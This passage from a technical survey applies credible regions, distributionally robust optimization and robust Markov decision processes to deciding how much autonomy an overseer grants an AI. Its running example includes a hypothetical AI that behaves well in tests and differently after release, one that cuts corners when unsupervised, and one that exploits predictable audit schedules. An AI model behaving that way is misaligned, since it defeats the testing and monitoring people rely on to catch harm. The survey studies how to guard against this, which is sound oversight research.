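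Credible regions can be much smaller when the prior is informative, but they can also exclude the hypothesis that matters most. After 500 clean tests in the running example, A has a probability of 98.8%, so a set containing only A is a 95% credible region. An overseer who used it would choose full autonomy, with a payoff of −1000 if C is true. A 99% region would have to include C. The level should therefore depend on how bad the excluded cases could be, not on the 95% convention.

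*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) describes a method that starts with every known type of threat, discards types that become implausible as observations arrive, and builds the ambiguity set directly from the transition models of those that remain.

### Why the set need not contain the truth

Petrik and Russell show that a guarantee about a policy does not require the set to contain the true kernel with high probability. Let v list the value of each possible next state under the chosen policy. The guarantee holds if, in every state, the worst row in the set for the policy's action gives an average of v no higher than the true row does. A set that contains the true row meets this condition for every possible v, but the overseer needs it to hold only for the chosen policy's v.

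Suppose the next states are worth 100 (normal), 90 (warning) and −1,000 (incident), and their true probabilities are 96%, 4% and 0%. The true average is 99.6. A set whose only row is 99%, 0% and 1% does not contain the true probabilities, but the average it gives, 89, is still a valid lower bound on the true average.

Petrik and Russell turn this into an algorithm that builds a small set that is safe for one guess at v, finds the best policy for that set, adds the new policy's values to the list, and repeats until the set is safe for the current policy. The algorithm may never finish, in which case it can fall back on credible regions. In a test with one transition, 200 simulated data sets and a 95% requirement, the confidence and credible regions never overstated the policy's value. The new sets did so about 5% of the time, which is the most the requirement allows. In two larger problems,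 no robust method overstated the policy's value, so even the new sets were more cautious than they had to be.

In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) drop the explicit set and directly compute the return that a policy achieves with the required posterior probability. In their example, two outcomes return 0.25 and a rare third returns −1. At 80% confidence, a credible region guarantees a return of only 0.025, while they report 0.17 for the direct calculation (the distribution they state implies about 0.15). They also prove that, in some directions, credible regions are larger than necessary by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of states. The practical loss from using a credible region varies. On an inventory problem, the direct method guaranteed a return of 458, compared with 370 for a plain credible region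 and 454 for one with tuned weights.

A set tailored to one policy provides no guarantees about another, so the overseer has to rebuild the set whenever permissions change.

### Hypotheses nobody thought of

All these methods assume that the true hypothesis is among the candidates. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make this assumption explicit in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They multiply each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, pick the hypothesis with the largest product, and use its harm prediction as the bound. They prove that, with enough independent data, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided the true hypothesis had a nonzero prior probability and no two hypotheses predict the same data.

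A and C violate the second condition. Suppose an action causes harm with probability 2% under A and with certainty under C. After the 500 clean tests, the products are about 0.020 for A and 0.011 for C, so the method picks A and reports 2% even if C is true. If the overseer has left out the true hypothesis, the posterior settles on the hypotheses that come closest to predicting the data as well as the true one, and their predictions of harm need not be close to the real risk.

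An overseer can at least bound the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure not seen before. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this by treating testing as a series of bets that the probability is below some level u. Each session multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + λ(u − z), where z is 1 if a new kind of failure appears and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the probability is at least u, the bets don't favour the bettor, so wealth is unlikely ever to reach 20 times the starting stake. Reaching that level therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the probability is below u. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times. Its bound stays valid even if the tester checks the result after every session and stops at will, whereas an ordinary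 confidence bound would not.

In simulations that resampled about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, testing took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. It took this many because many kinds of failure were rare, with 538 kinds in at most 1,033 failed sessions. An overseer could use the certified figure as the failure rate of a catch-all hypothesis in H. The overseer would still have to guess how much harm such a failure would do, and C would add nothing to the count, since it shows no failures until release.

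### Tests that are not independent

The 3/n bound requires independent trials, which published results often lack. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task. The paper notes that a reported 0% with no denominator does not establish that the count was zero. If 1,000 clean runs consist of 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, and attempts at the same task always have the same outcome, the evidence amounts to 50 trials and the bound is about 6%, not 0.3%.

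Doubt about independence can also make further testing counterproductive. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to conservative Bayesian inference, the probability that one failure follows another. The assessor states how confident they are that failures cluster. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and needs to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Failure-free tests at first raise the guaranteed confidence but eventually lower it. This happens because an excellent system is likely to pass a very long series of tests, but an unreliable one is even more likely to appear to pass if the tests are all easy or its failures go unnoticed.

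The decline doesn't occur if the software might be perfect, but confidence still can't rise above θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ), where θ is now the prior probability of perfection and b is the required bound. With θ = 70% and φ = 10%, unlimited clean testing leaves the overseer only 87.5% confident. Reaching 95% would require φ to start below about 3.7%. A 70% chance of perfection is hardly plausible for software that depends on machine learning, so the case in which confidence falls is more relevant to AI.

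The simplest remedy is to count distinct tasks instead of runs and to vary the tasks widely. Salako and Zhao also find that a few failures can eventually support more confidence than none, because failures are evidence that the tests can expose problems. An overseer can get part of this benefit by planting known faults among the test cases and checking that the reviewers catch them.

### A changed AI or a changed setting

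Test results may not carry over when developers update a system or users bring new tasks. Zhao and colleagues study how much an old version's record counts towards a new one. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and the method again gives the worst case. Suppose the old vehicle has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no miles of its own. At 99% it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed for a fresh start with 90% confidence that the new version meets the safety goal, because here the assessor has no direct belief about the new version. An overseer who cannot say why an update should be safe therefore gains little from the old record, and may do better to gather separate evidence about the new version.

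If deployment differs from testing only in the mix of tasks, and the difference is known, reweighting can correct for it. In their betting method, Li and colleagues weight each new kind of failure by the task's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in testing. If financial tasks make up 10% of real use but 2% of tests, a new kind of failure on one of them counts five times. The ratio must be known and bounded, so reweighting can't correct for a type of task that nobody tested.

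Reweighting also assumes that the AI handles a given task the same way before and after release, but C does not. Santos-Grueiro's limit on how far behaviour can differ could be added to the tested failure bound, but even the 10 points in the earlier example would raise a bound of 0.3% to 10.3% in deployment. Staged release avoids relying on tests alone. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues for autonomous vehicles in which early deployment is limited to contain the risk, and each period of safe operation tightens the conservative prediction for the next.

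## Distributionally robust optimization: worst cases near a best estimate

An overseer with a best estimate of the weights on H, and a radius for how far off it might be, still has to choose a policy. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) selects the policy whose worst-case value within that radius is highest. If ŵ is the nominal estimate, r the radius and d a distance between weightings, the overseer solves

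max over π of [ min over all w with d(w, ŵ) ≤ r of Σ w(h)U(π, h) ].

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

Even an overseer who is content with expected value has a reason to consider DRO. Estimates contain errors, and someone who picks the option with the highest estimated payoff tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse. Planning for the worst case near the estimate reduces it. Full autonomy is very exposed to the curse because its lead in estimated payoff depends heavily on the weight of C.

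### Total variation in the running example

The total variation distance between two weightings is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is half the sum of absolute differences; Petrik and Russell use the full sum. Within a radius e, an imagined adversary can move a total probability of e between hypotheses, and lowers a policy's expected payoff most by moving it from the policy's best hypothesis to its worst. All three policies that deploy the AI do best under A and worst under C. Their payoffs under A and C differ by 1,100 for full autonomy, 180 for limited permissions and 50 for human approval.

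| Policy | Worst-case value | Best choice when e is |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 81.8 − 1100e | below about 0.7% |
| Limited permissions | 75.5 − 180e | about 0.7% to 28% |
| Human approval | 39.05 − 50e | about 28% to 78% |
| No deployment | 0 | above about 78% |

(The formulas hold up to e = 90%, when A has no weight left to lose.)

Any value of e between 1% and 28% leads to limited permissions, so two people who disagree widely about how far to trust the estimate can still agree on the policy. Full autonomy requires the overseer to be confident that the weight of C is right to within 0.7 percentage points.

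Since the same shift from A to C is worst for every policy, the overseer could have made the same choices by adding e to the weight of C and using expected value. DRO differs from this single adjustment when policies have different weak points, because it then evaluates each policy under its own worst case.

The 500 clean tests raise the first threshold from about 0.7% to 1.1% because they remove most of the weight on B, under which full autonomy does worse than limited permissions. But they don't change the odds of A against C, so they give the overseer no reason to choose a smaller e for shifts between those two.

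### Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets

Under total variation, raising C from 1% to 2% uses as much of the radius as raising B from 9% to 10%. Other distances, called divergences, depend on the ratio w(h)/ŵ(h), so doubling C's small weight uses more of the radius than increasing B's larger weight by a ninth.

The Pearson chi-squared divergence is Σ (w(h) − ŵ(h))²/ŵ(h). With radius r, a policy's worst-case value is

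μ − σ√r,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its payoff under ŵ. This follows from a result in Kuhn and colleagues' survey: the squared change in the mean of any payoff, divided by the payoff's variance under ŵ, is never more than the divergence. The worst weighting multiplies each ŵ(h) by 1 − √r(U(π, h) − μ)/σ. The formula is exact only while none of these factors is negative, which requires √r to be at most σ divided by the gap between the highest payoff and the mean. Beyond that point it is too pessimistic. In the example, σ is about 111 for full autonomy, 20 for limited permissions and 5 for human approval, so the rule penalises full autonomy heavily for its variability.

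The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ w(h) ln(w(h)/ŵ(h)). Here the worst-case value is

max over λ > 0 of [ −λ ln Σ ŵ(h) exp(−U(π, h)/λ) − λr ].

This is the dual of the original problem. It replaces a search over weightings with a search over a single number, λ, which sets the penalty for distance from ŵ. Any λ gives a lower bound on the worst-case payoff, and the best λ makes the bound exact. If the maximum occurs at a positive λ, the worst weighting is proportional to ŵ(h) exp(−U(π, h)/λ), so the weight of a hypothesis grows exponentially as its payoff falls.

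The radii at which the choice changes look very different under the three distances:

| Distance | Full autonomy to limited permissions | Limited permissions to human approval | Human approval to no deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0068 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Pearson chi-squared | 0.0047 | 6.3 | 60 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.0020 | 0.74 | 3.2 |

At the first switch, however, the worst case for full autonomy gives C a weight of about 1.7% under all three. The shape of the set matters more at larger radii. At the second switch, the worst case for limited permissions under total variation gives C 29% and leaves B at 9%, while under chi-squared it gives C about 24% and B 38%. An overseer who takes a radius from another application should therefore convert it into weights on named hypotheses before using it.

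### Moment and Wasserstein sets

A moment set is defined by averages instead of distances, and contains every weighting of the hypotheses that gives certain quantities expected values in a stated range. The dual problem is to find a linear function of those quantities, plus a constant, that never exceeds the policy's payoff under any hypothesis and whose minimum expected value over the range is as high as possible. That minimum equals the policy's worst-case value, provided the range is closed, bounded and convex and isn't confined to the edge of the possible expected values.

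Suppose the overseer trusts only an expected test failure rate of 0.09%. An AI fails 1% of tests under B and none under A or C, so B must have a probability of 9%, but the other 91% could all fall on C. The worst-case value of full autonomy is then −908, and the overseer does not deploy. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that moment sets rest on the "curious assumption" that someone knows certain averages exactly and nothing else. Here the overseer does know more, since the nominal estimate gives C a probability of only 1%.

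The Wasserstein distance treats probability as a mass that someone has to transport. Moving one unit from hypothesis h to hypothesis h′ costs d(h, h′), and the distance between two weightings is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. With a transport budget ε, the worst-case value is

max over λ ≥ 0 of [ Σ ŵ(h) min over h′ of (U(π, h′) + λd(h, h′)) − λε ].

The adversary replaces each hypothesis with a worse one but incurs a penalty of λ per unit of distance between them. If every pair of hypotheses is one unit apart, this reduces to the total variation case.

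Gao and Kleywegt use three images to show why nearness between values can matter: an original, a copy that has lost some contrast, and a version too dark to show much detail. They compare the images' histograms of grey levels. The KL divergence from the copy is 5.05 for the original but only 2.33 for the dark version, so any KL ball around the copy that contains the original also contains the dark version. This happens because KL compares the weights at each grey level separately, without accounting for how close the levels are to each other. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 for the original and 84.0 for the dark version, which correctly places the original closer to the copy.

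### Hypotheses with zero weight

In a KL ball of the usual form, a hypothesis with a nominal weight of zero keeps a weight of zero at every radius, because any positive weight would make w(h) ln(w(h)/ŵ(h)) infinite. The same is true of the Pearson chi-squared ball, but total variation and Wasserstein balls can contain distributions that give such hypotheses positive weight.

Suppose the overseer gives C no weight and leaves A and B at ten to one. Limited permissions beat human approval under both A and B, so DRO with a KL ball never selects human approval or no deployment, however large the radius. With a total variation ball, the choice still changes at radii of about 1.7%, 29% and 79%. An overseer might enlarge a KL ball many times to be cautious and still never allow for C.

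Reversing the KL divergence to Σ ŵ(h) ln(ŵ(h)/w(h)) removes the problem, because a hypothesis with zero nominal weight then adds nothing to the sum. Kuhn and colleagues call the resulting set a likelihood set because, when centered on a data set, it contains the distributions that make the data sufficiently likely. After n tasks without a failure, a likelihood set with radius (ln 20)/n allows failure rates of up to about 3/n, which is the classical bound from the last section. A KL ball of the usual form around the same record allows only a failure rate of zero.

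A best estimate can easily give zero weight to a goal the AI might have, because audits can miss a goal that nobody thought to look for. No ball can give weight to a hypothesis that is missing from H, so an overseer who wants protection against unsuspected goals has to include in H a catch-all hypothesis with pessimistic payoffs and use a set that can give it weight.

The catch-all's payoffs then matter a lot. If it is ten times as bad as C under both full autonomy and limited permissions, the first threshold under total variation falls from 0.7% to 0.07%. Gao and Kleywegt criticise some divergences, including the one behind the likelihood set, for this kind of behaviour, in which the amount of probability the adversary can move to an outcome depends on the radius but not on how extreme the outcome is. A Wasserstein ball can limit the shift if the catch-all is far from the other hypotheses,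 but someone has to choose that distance.

A network-planning example in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) shows both the value of allowing for unseen events and the weakness of total variation. A planner buys capacity on routes through three nodes that rarely fail. Plans based on observed frequencies alone needed at least 1,000 samples to come within 5% of the best expected cost. Plans that used a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001 did much better and varied less from one sample to the next. Plans that used total variation were no better than those based on frequencies alone at any radius, because total variation adds only the worst outcome, in which all three nodes fail and buying capacity can't help.

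A catch-all hypothesis could have the same problem. If every policy that deploys the AI is equally disastrous under it, it can give the overseer a reason not to deploy but cannot help them choose among the deployment policies. Its payoffs should therefore reflect what each safeguard would still prevent.

### What the statistical guarantee assumes

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, prove that DRO can give a guarantee from a finite amount of data. The decision maker draws N independent samples of an uncertain quantity ξ from its true distribution, gives each a weight of 1/N, and centres a Wasserstein ball on the resulting empirical distribution. The theorem assumes light tails, meaning that the average of exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ) is finite for some a > 1. With a suitable radius, the ball contains the true distribution with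 probability at least 1 − β, and whenever it does, the chosen decision's true expected loss is at most its worst-case expected loss over the ball.

The radius shrinks slowly as data accumulates if ξ has many dimensions. With m dimensions, where m is above 2, halving the radius takes about 2ᵐ times as much data, or roughly a thousand times as much for ten dimensions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the theoretical radius too conservative for practice and recommend calibrating it on the data.

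They also show that the worst case is often easy to compute, even though it ranges over infinitely many distributions. If the possible values of ξ form a closed convex set, the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions, and some technical conditions hold, the problem reduces to a finite convex program, and in many cases to a linear one. This result doesn't cover a list of separate hypotheses, which is not a convex set because it contains nothing halfway between A and C. But with only a handful of hypotheses, the worst case is a small linear program anyway.

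The statistical assumptions are a more serious obstacle. For a finite list of K outcomes at most D apart, Subramanyam and colleagues prove that a radius of

D√[(K ln(N + 1) + ln(1/β))/(2N)]

is enough. With three hypotheses one unit apart and 95% confidence, 1,000 samples give a radius of about 0.11, which is well inside the range for limited permissions. Getting below the threshold for full autonomy would take about 450,000.

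Each of these samples would have to be an independent draw of an AI's goals from the same process that produced the AI in question. The overseer has only one AI, and training thousands of similar ones would not help, because nobody could observe their goals either.

The overseer instead has judgements, in the form of audit reports, forecasts, and arguments about what training tends to produce. Ten experts who have read the same audit are not ten independent samples, and an expert's estimate of 1% for C is not an observation of C. The light-tails assumption holds, since any finite list satisfies it. But Gao and Kleywegt point out that the notion of a true distribution does not apply to an event that happens once or not at all. In that case there is no true distribution for the ball to contain, so a confidence level for the ball has no meaning.

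DRO over H is therefore a decision rule without a statistical guarantee. It can still be reasonable, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin expected utility do not require the set of priors to come from data. The guarantee is more useful for individual task outcomes, where an overseer may have thousands of nearly independent observations and the mix of tasks may stay the same after release. An overseer can set the radius for ordinary failures from data, but has to choose the radius for C by judgement and should say so.

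### Distances between goals

A Wasserstein ball over hypotheses also requires a distance between goals, and the obvious candidates give very different answers.

One option is to measure the distance between two goals by how differently AIs with those goals behave in tests. A and C are then at distance zero, so the adversary can move all of A's weight to C even with a radius of zero. The worst-case value of full autonomy is then −908, as it was for the moment set, and the overseer does not deploy.

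Another option, comparing the reward functions number by number, has two problems. The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that potential shaping can make two reward functions differ greatly even though the same actions are best under both. Small differences can also matter a great deal. The plain and evasive rewards in the earlier example never differed by more than one point, but they led to opposite choices after release. A distance that ignored shaping would solve only the first problem.

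If distance is measured by what the AIs would do after release, C is far from A, so the adversary can move less weight to C at a given radius. This distance therefore gives the least protection against C, the hypothesis under which the AI would do the most damage. Suppose C is ten units from both A and B, while A and B are one unit apart. The switch from full autonomy to limited permissions then comes at a radius of about 0.079 instead of 0.0068. The worst case for limited permissions also changes, because the adversary now gains more from moving weight to B than to C.

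Subramanyam and colleagues suggest that when the uncertain events are equipment failures, a good distance should make outcomes close to each other about equally probable and place rarer outcomes further from the normal state. Engineers can often meet both conditions by counting failed components. For an AI's goals, the second condition requires knowing which goals are rare, which is what the overseer is trying to find out.

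Total variation avoids the problem by treating all hypotheses as equally far apart. This is crude, but it makes the radius easy to interpret as the amount of probability that might be misplaced. Total variation seems the better default for a short list of hypotheses. An overseer who prefers a Wasserstein ball should at least check whether a different distance would lead to a different policy.

### Separate limits for separate evidence

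A single radius fits badly when the evidence is strong on some points and weak on others, as it is for B and C. Recent work divides the ambiguity set into parts that reflect different evidence.

In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) split the possible outcomes into regions and give each region its own transport budget. They tested this on the placement of two fire stations, using 100 simulated data sets of 100 incidents each. Separate budgets gave a lower true expected cost than a single Wasserstein ball calibrated to the same confidence level in 93% of trials for one station and 68% for the other. However, they assumed that the true distribution belonged to a known family when setting the budgets, and they have not yet derived a finite-sample guarantee.

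An overseer could use types of task as the regions. Suppose there are many test results for coding and few for finance. A single budget large enough to cover the uncertainty about finance would also let the adversary assume implausibly many failures in coding. Separate budgets would avoid this problem.

Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build one ambiguity set for each source of evidence and keep only the distributions that belong to every set. The type of set can match the flaw in the source. Total variation suits data in which a fraction of the entries may be wrong, while a Wasserstein ball suits data from a population that differs somewhat from the one of interest.

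In the running example, suppose the overseer distrusts the nominal estimate enough to set e at 30%. DRO then selects human approval, with a worst-case value of about 24. Suppose a separate examination of the AI's internals also supports a limit of 5% on the weight of C. Within both limits, the adversary can move only 4% to C and must move the other 26% to B. The worst-case value is then 60.5 for limited permissions, 35.75 for human approval and 17 for full autonomy. The added limit therefore changes the choice to limited permissions and more than doubles the worst-case value of the chosen policy.

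An overseer with a few hypotheses can solve the problem exactly, but the computation becomes hard with many sources. Şen and colleagues cite a proof by Rychener and colleagues that even deciding whether a collection of Wasserstein balls has any distribution in common is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Şen and colleagues propose an approximation that never understates the worst-case loss, and they prove that it is tighter than some common ways of averaging the sources into a single set. In an experiment with a classifier trained on noisy summary statistics, the approximation roughly halved the excess loss from using one source alone.

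Intersecting the sets helps only if every set contains the right weights. If the method behind the 5% limit works only on planted goals, the intersection may exclude the right weights while appearing better supported than either set alone. Combining behavioural tests and audits is especially dangerous when both miss C in the same way, because their agreement looks like confirmation. An empty intersection at least shows that one of the sources is wrong.

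## Robust Markov decision processes: planning oversight over time

The last section treated the overseer's problem as one choice with one payoff under each hypothesis. In practice, oversight is a series of decisions, each of which affects what happens next. A serious incident, for example, may end the deployment and lose all the work the AI would have done later. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) applies worst-case reasoning to a series of decisions by replacing the single transition kernel of an ordinary MDP with a set of kernels.

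### From hypotheses to kernels

In each period the overseer sees the state s and picks a setting a, such as autonomy or supervision. The AI responds with some behaviour u, and the world moves to a new state s′. A hypothesis h predicts the probability μ_h(u | s, a) of each response. If T(s′ | s, a, u) is the probability of reaching s′ after response u, the kernel under h is

P_h(s, a, s′) = Σ_u μ_h(u | s, a) T(s′ | s, a, u).

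The AI's goals affect only μ_h, while T describes the world and is the same under every hypothesis. A set of hypotheses therefore gives a set of kernels. If the overseer is also unsure about T, the set of kernels has to be larger.

Suppose careful work leads to an incident 0.1% of the time and corner-cutting 2% of the time. Under A, the AI always works carefully, so the incident probability is 0.1% with or without supervision. Under B, it always cuts corners when it works autonomously, but does so in one task in twenty when supervised. The incident probability under B is therefore 2% with autonomy and about 0.2% with supervision (0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%).

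The state has to include everything the AI's response depends on. Under C, the AI behaves well in tests and differently after release, so the state must record whether the AI has been released. An overseer who left this out would use the AI's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour after release.

### Rectangular sets

Let 𝒫 be the set of kernels. The worst-case value of a policy π is the lowest R(π, P) for any P in 𝒫, and the robust MDP problem is to find the policy with the highest worst-case value:

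max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ].

This problem is much easier to solve if the set is rectangular, meaning that an imagined adversary can choose the worst case for each part of the kernel separately. There are two versions of the condition:

- A set is **s-rectangular** if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities in each state without regard to those in other states. Formally, 𝒫 is the product of one set 𝒫(s) for each state.
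- A set is **sa-rectangular** if the adversary can also choose separately for each action within a state. Here 𝒫 is the product of one set 𝒫(s, a) for each pair of state and action.

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) independently developed the theory for sa-rectangular sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) extended it to s-rectangular sets, a class that includes every sa-rectangular set.

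A list of hypotheses is usually not rectangular, because each hypothesis fixes the AI's behaviour in every state. The overseer can make it rectangular by adding every combination of the hypotheses' rows. If two hypotheses differ under each of three actions in each of ten states, the smallest s-rectangular set containing them has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kernels, and the smallest sa-rectangular set has 2³⁰, or about a billion. Most of these kernels describe an AI that acts on one set of goals in some states and on another set elsewhere. Adding kernels cannot raise a policy's worst-case value, so that value is still a valid lower bound on how the policy performs under each original hypothesis, though it is sometimes very pessimistic.

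### The robust Bellman equation

For an sa-rectangular set, let V(s) be the highest worst-case value that the overseer can achieve from state s. These values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] }.

The overseer picks the best setting, the adversary picks the worst row p for that setting, and the discounted value of the next state accounts for everything that follows. Rectangularity makes this recursion correct. Without it, the adversary's choice in one state could limit its choices in others, and the worst rows for the different states might not all belong to the same kernel in 𝒫.

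Robust value iteration solves the equation as follows:

1. Start with V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For each state and action, find the row in 𝒫(s, a) that gives the lowest average of r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′). This average is the action's score.
3. Replace V(s) with the highest score in that state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ) in one sweep. Every value is then within ε of the correct one.
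5. In each state, choose the action with the highest score.

The method converges because each sweep shrinks errors. Suppose two tables of values differ by at most d in any state. For any given row, the discounted averages in step 2 then differ by at most γd. Taking the lowest over rows and then the highest over actions cannot increase this difference, so after one sweep the tables differ by at most γd. Repeated sweeps therefore converge to the same solution from any starting table, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

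The extra computation is small for many sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce step 2 for Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets to a search over a single number, like the search over λ in the last section. They conclude that solving a discounted robust MDP to within ε takes longer than solving an ordinary one by a factor that grows only like log(1/ε). If 𝒫(s, a) is a list of K rows, perhaps one for each hypothesis, step 2 compares K averages, and the running time rises by a factor of K.

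Nilim and El Ghaoui consider uncertainty sets defined by KL divergence in both directions. Their likelihood sets, which use the reversed divergence, are safer when incidents are rare. As the last section explained, if the record contains no incidents, every distribution in the usual KL ball around it gives incidents zero probability.

### Autonomy or supervision

An invented example illustrates the method. In each period of normal operation, the overseer chooses between autonomy, which yields a reward of 10, and supervision, which yields 6 because checking takes time. An incident subtracts 300 and ends the deployment, with no further reward. The discount factor is 0.95. Each range of incident probability runs from the figure for A to the figure for B.

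If the overseer always uses a setting that earns r with incident probability q, the value V satisfies V = r − 300q + 0.95(1 − q)V. Solving for V gives

V = (r − 300q)/(0.05 + 0.95q).

| Setting | Incident probability | Best-case value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.1% to 2% | 190 | 58 |
| Supervision | 0.1% to 0.2% | 112 | 104 |

The robust choice is supervision. An overseer who planned with a best estimate of 0.5% for autonomy would choose autonomy instead, because they would value it at about 155, which is more than the highest possible value of supervision.

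Value iteration finds the robust choice, supervision, in the first sweep. Autonomy scores 10 − 0.02 × 300 = 4 and supervision scores 6 − 0.002 × 300 = 5.4, so the value of normal operation becomes 5.4. It rises to 10.5 in the second sweep and 15.4 in the third, and approaches 104 as further sweeps add later periods. The general guarantee for the policy is looser than the one for the values. According to Grand-Clément, if the values are within ε of the solution, the policy may fall short by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 38ε here. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the overseer would need values within about 0.026 of the solution, which takes at most 167 sweeps.

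The choice changes to autonomy if the upper limit on the incident probability under autonomy is below about 1.2%. An overseer who looked only one period ahead would put the threshold at about 1.5%, where 10 − 300q equals supervision's worst-case score of 5.4. This threshold is too high because it counts only the immediate loss of 300 from an incident and ignores the loss of the rest of the deployment, which is worth about 104 under supervision. For upper limits between 1.2% and 1.5%, the overseer would therefore wrongly choose autonomy.

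Including C would make both worst-case values negative if C could cause incidents in more than 2% of supervised periods and more than 3.3% of autonomous ones. The overseer would then not deploy the AI.

Grand-Clément also proves that if the set is s-rectangular, convex, closed and bounded, it contains a worst-case kernel for which the robust policy is optimal in the ordinary sense. The overseer can interpret the policy by examining that kernel and asking what kind of AI would behave that way. In the example, the worst-case kernel is the one for B, so making the set rectangular added no pessimism. In a larger problem, the kernel might combine B's behaviour in some states with C's in others. If no plausible AI would behave like that, the set is probably too loose.

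### When a fixed rule is enough

A stationary policy uses only the current state, so an overseer can write it down as a table and apply it for as long as the deployment lasts. Whether such a policy can be optimal depends on the set:

| Ambiguity set (closed and bounded) | What an optimal policy may need |
|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | One fixed action in each state |
| s-rectangular and convex | Fixed probabilities of actions in each state |
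| s-rectangular but not convex | The history of earlier states and actions |
| Not rectangular | The history of earlier states and actions |

The choice between the two kinds of rectangularity depends partly on what the AI can observe. If the AI knows the overseer's setting before it responds, it can respond differently to each one, and an sa-rectangular set is appropriate. If it cannot tell which setting applies, its response probabilities must be the same for all of them. This links the rows for different actions in the same state, so the set may be s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) describes the difference as a game in which the adversary chooses after seeing the action if the set is sa-rectangular, and before seeing it if the set is s-rectangular.

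*A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that translates easily to oversight. Suppose an overseer can check either the AI's code or its messages, but not both. The outcome is worth 100 if the overseer checks the part that contains the problem and 50 otherwise. The probability that the problem is in the messages is between 10% and 90%. If the AI can see which part the overseer will check, the worst-case expected value is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. If the AI can't see this, the overseer can check each part half the time and expect 75 wherever the problem is. Always checking the same part would still guarantee only 55.

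The gain from randomising can be larger. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the decision maker chooses between two actions. With probability p, the first earns 1 and ends the process. With probability 1 − p, the second earns 2 and ends it. Otherwise nothing happens and the decision maker chooses again, with a discount factor of 0.5. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, always choosing the same action guarantees nothing, because the adversary can set the probability of a reward to zero. Choosing the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%, guarantees about 0.85. Grand-Clément also shows that an optimal policy needs to randomise over only a few actions if the uncertainty in each state is simple. With one unknown number per state, as here, two actions are enough.

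In the oversight version, the guarantee falls back to 55 if the AI can predict which part the overseer will check, for instance because checks follow a regular schedule. An overseer who isn't sure of keeping the choice hidden should use the sa-rectangular set.

The first row of the table above implies that no policy in the autonomy example has a worst-case value above 104, even one that learns from experience. Learning can help greatly if the true incident probability is low, but the worst-case value depends only on the case in which it is high. This resembles Savage's objection that maximin can ignore even extensive information.

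### Behaviour that changes over time

In a robust MDP as defined, the adversary picks one kernel and keeps it for the whole deployment. Nilim and El Ghaoui compare this with a version in which the adversary can choose a new kernel from the set each period. With sa-rectangular sets, discounting and an infinite horizon, the two versions have the same optimal value. Over a finite horizon the values can differ, but the gap shrinks by a factor of γ with each added period.

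The result is useful when the AI might change its behaviour. Suppose it works carefully for a hundred periods and then starts cutting corners. The overseer doesn't need to know when the change will come, because the worst-case value of 104 covers every possible date. The guarantee requires only that the AI's behaviour in each period stays within the set. A set based on data from the first hundred periods might not include the later corner-cutting.

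Iyengar warns that it is not always appropriate to assume an adversary who can choose independently in every period, and calls the assumption "particularly troublesome" when the horizon is infinite. If an incident in one state makes incidents elsewhere less likely, perhaps because the overseer fixes a shared fault, a rectangular set leaves out that connection. Iyengar finds the assumption's effects less serious if the decision maker uses only stationary policies.

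### Why general sets are hard

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a policy can be difficult. It is NP-hard to decide whether a fixed policy's worst-case value over a general uncertainty set is below a given number, even if the set is convex with flat sides. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from work by Goh and colleagues, shows where the difficulty comes from.

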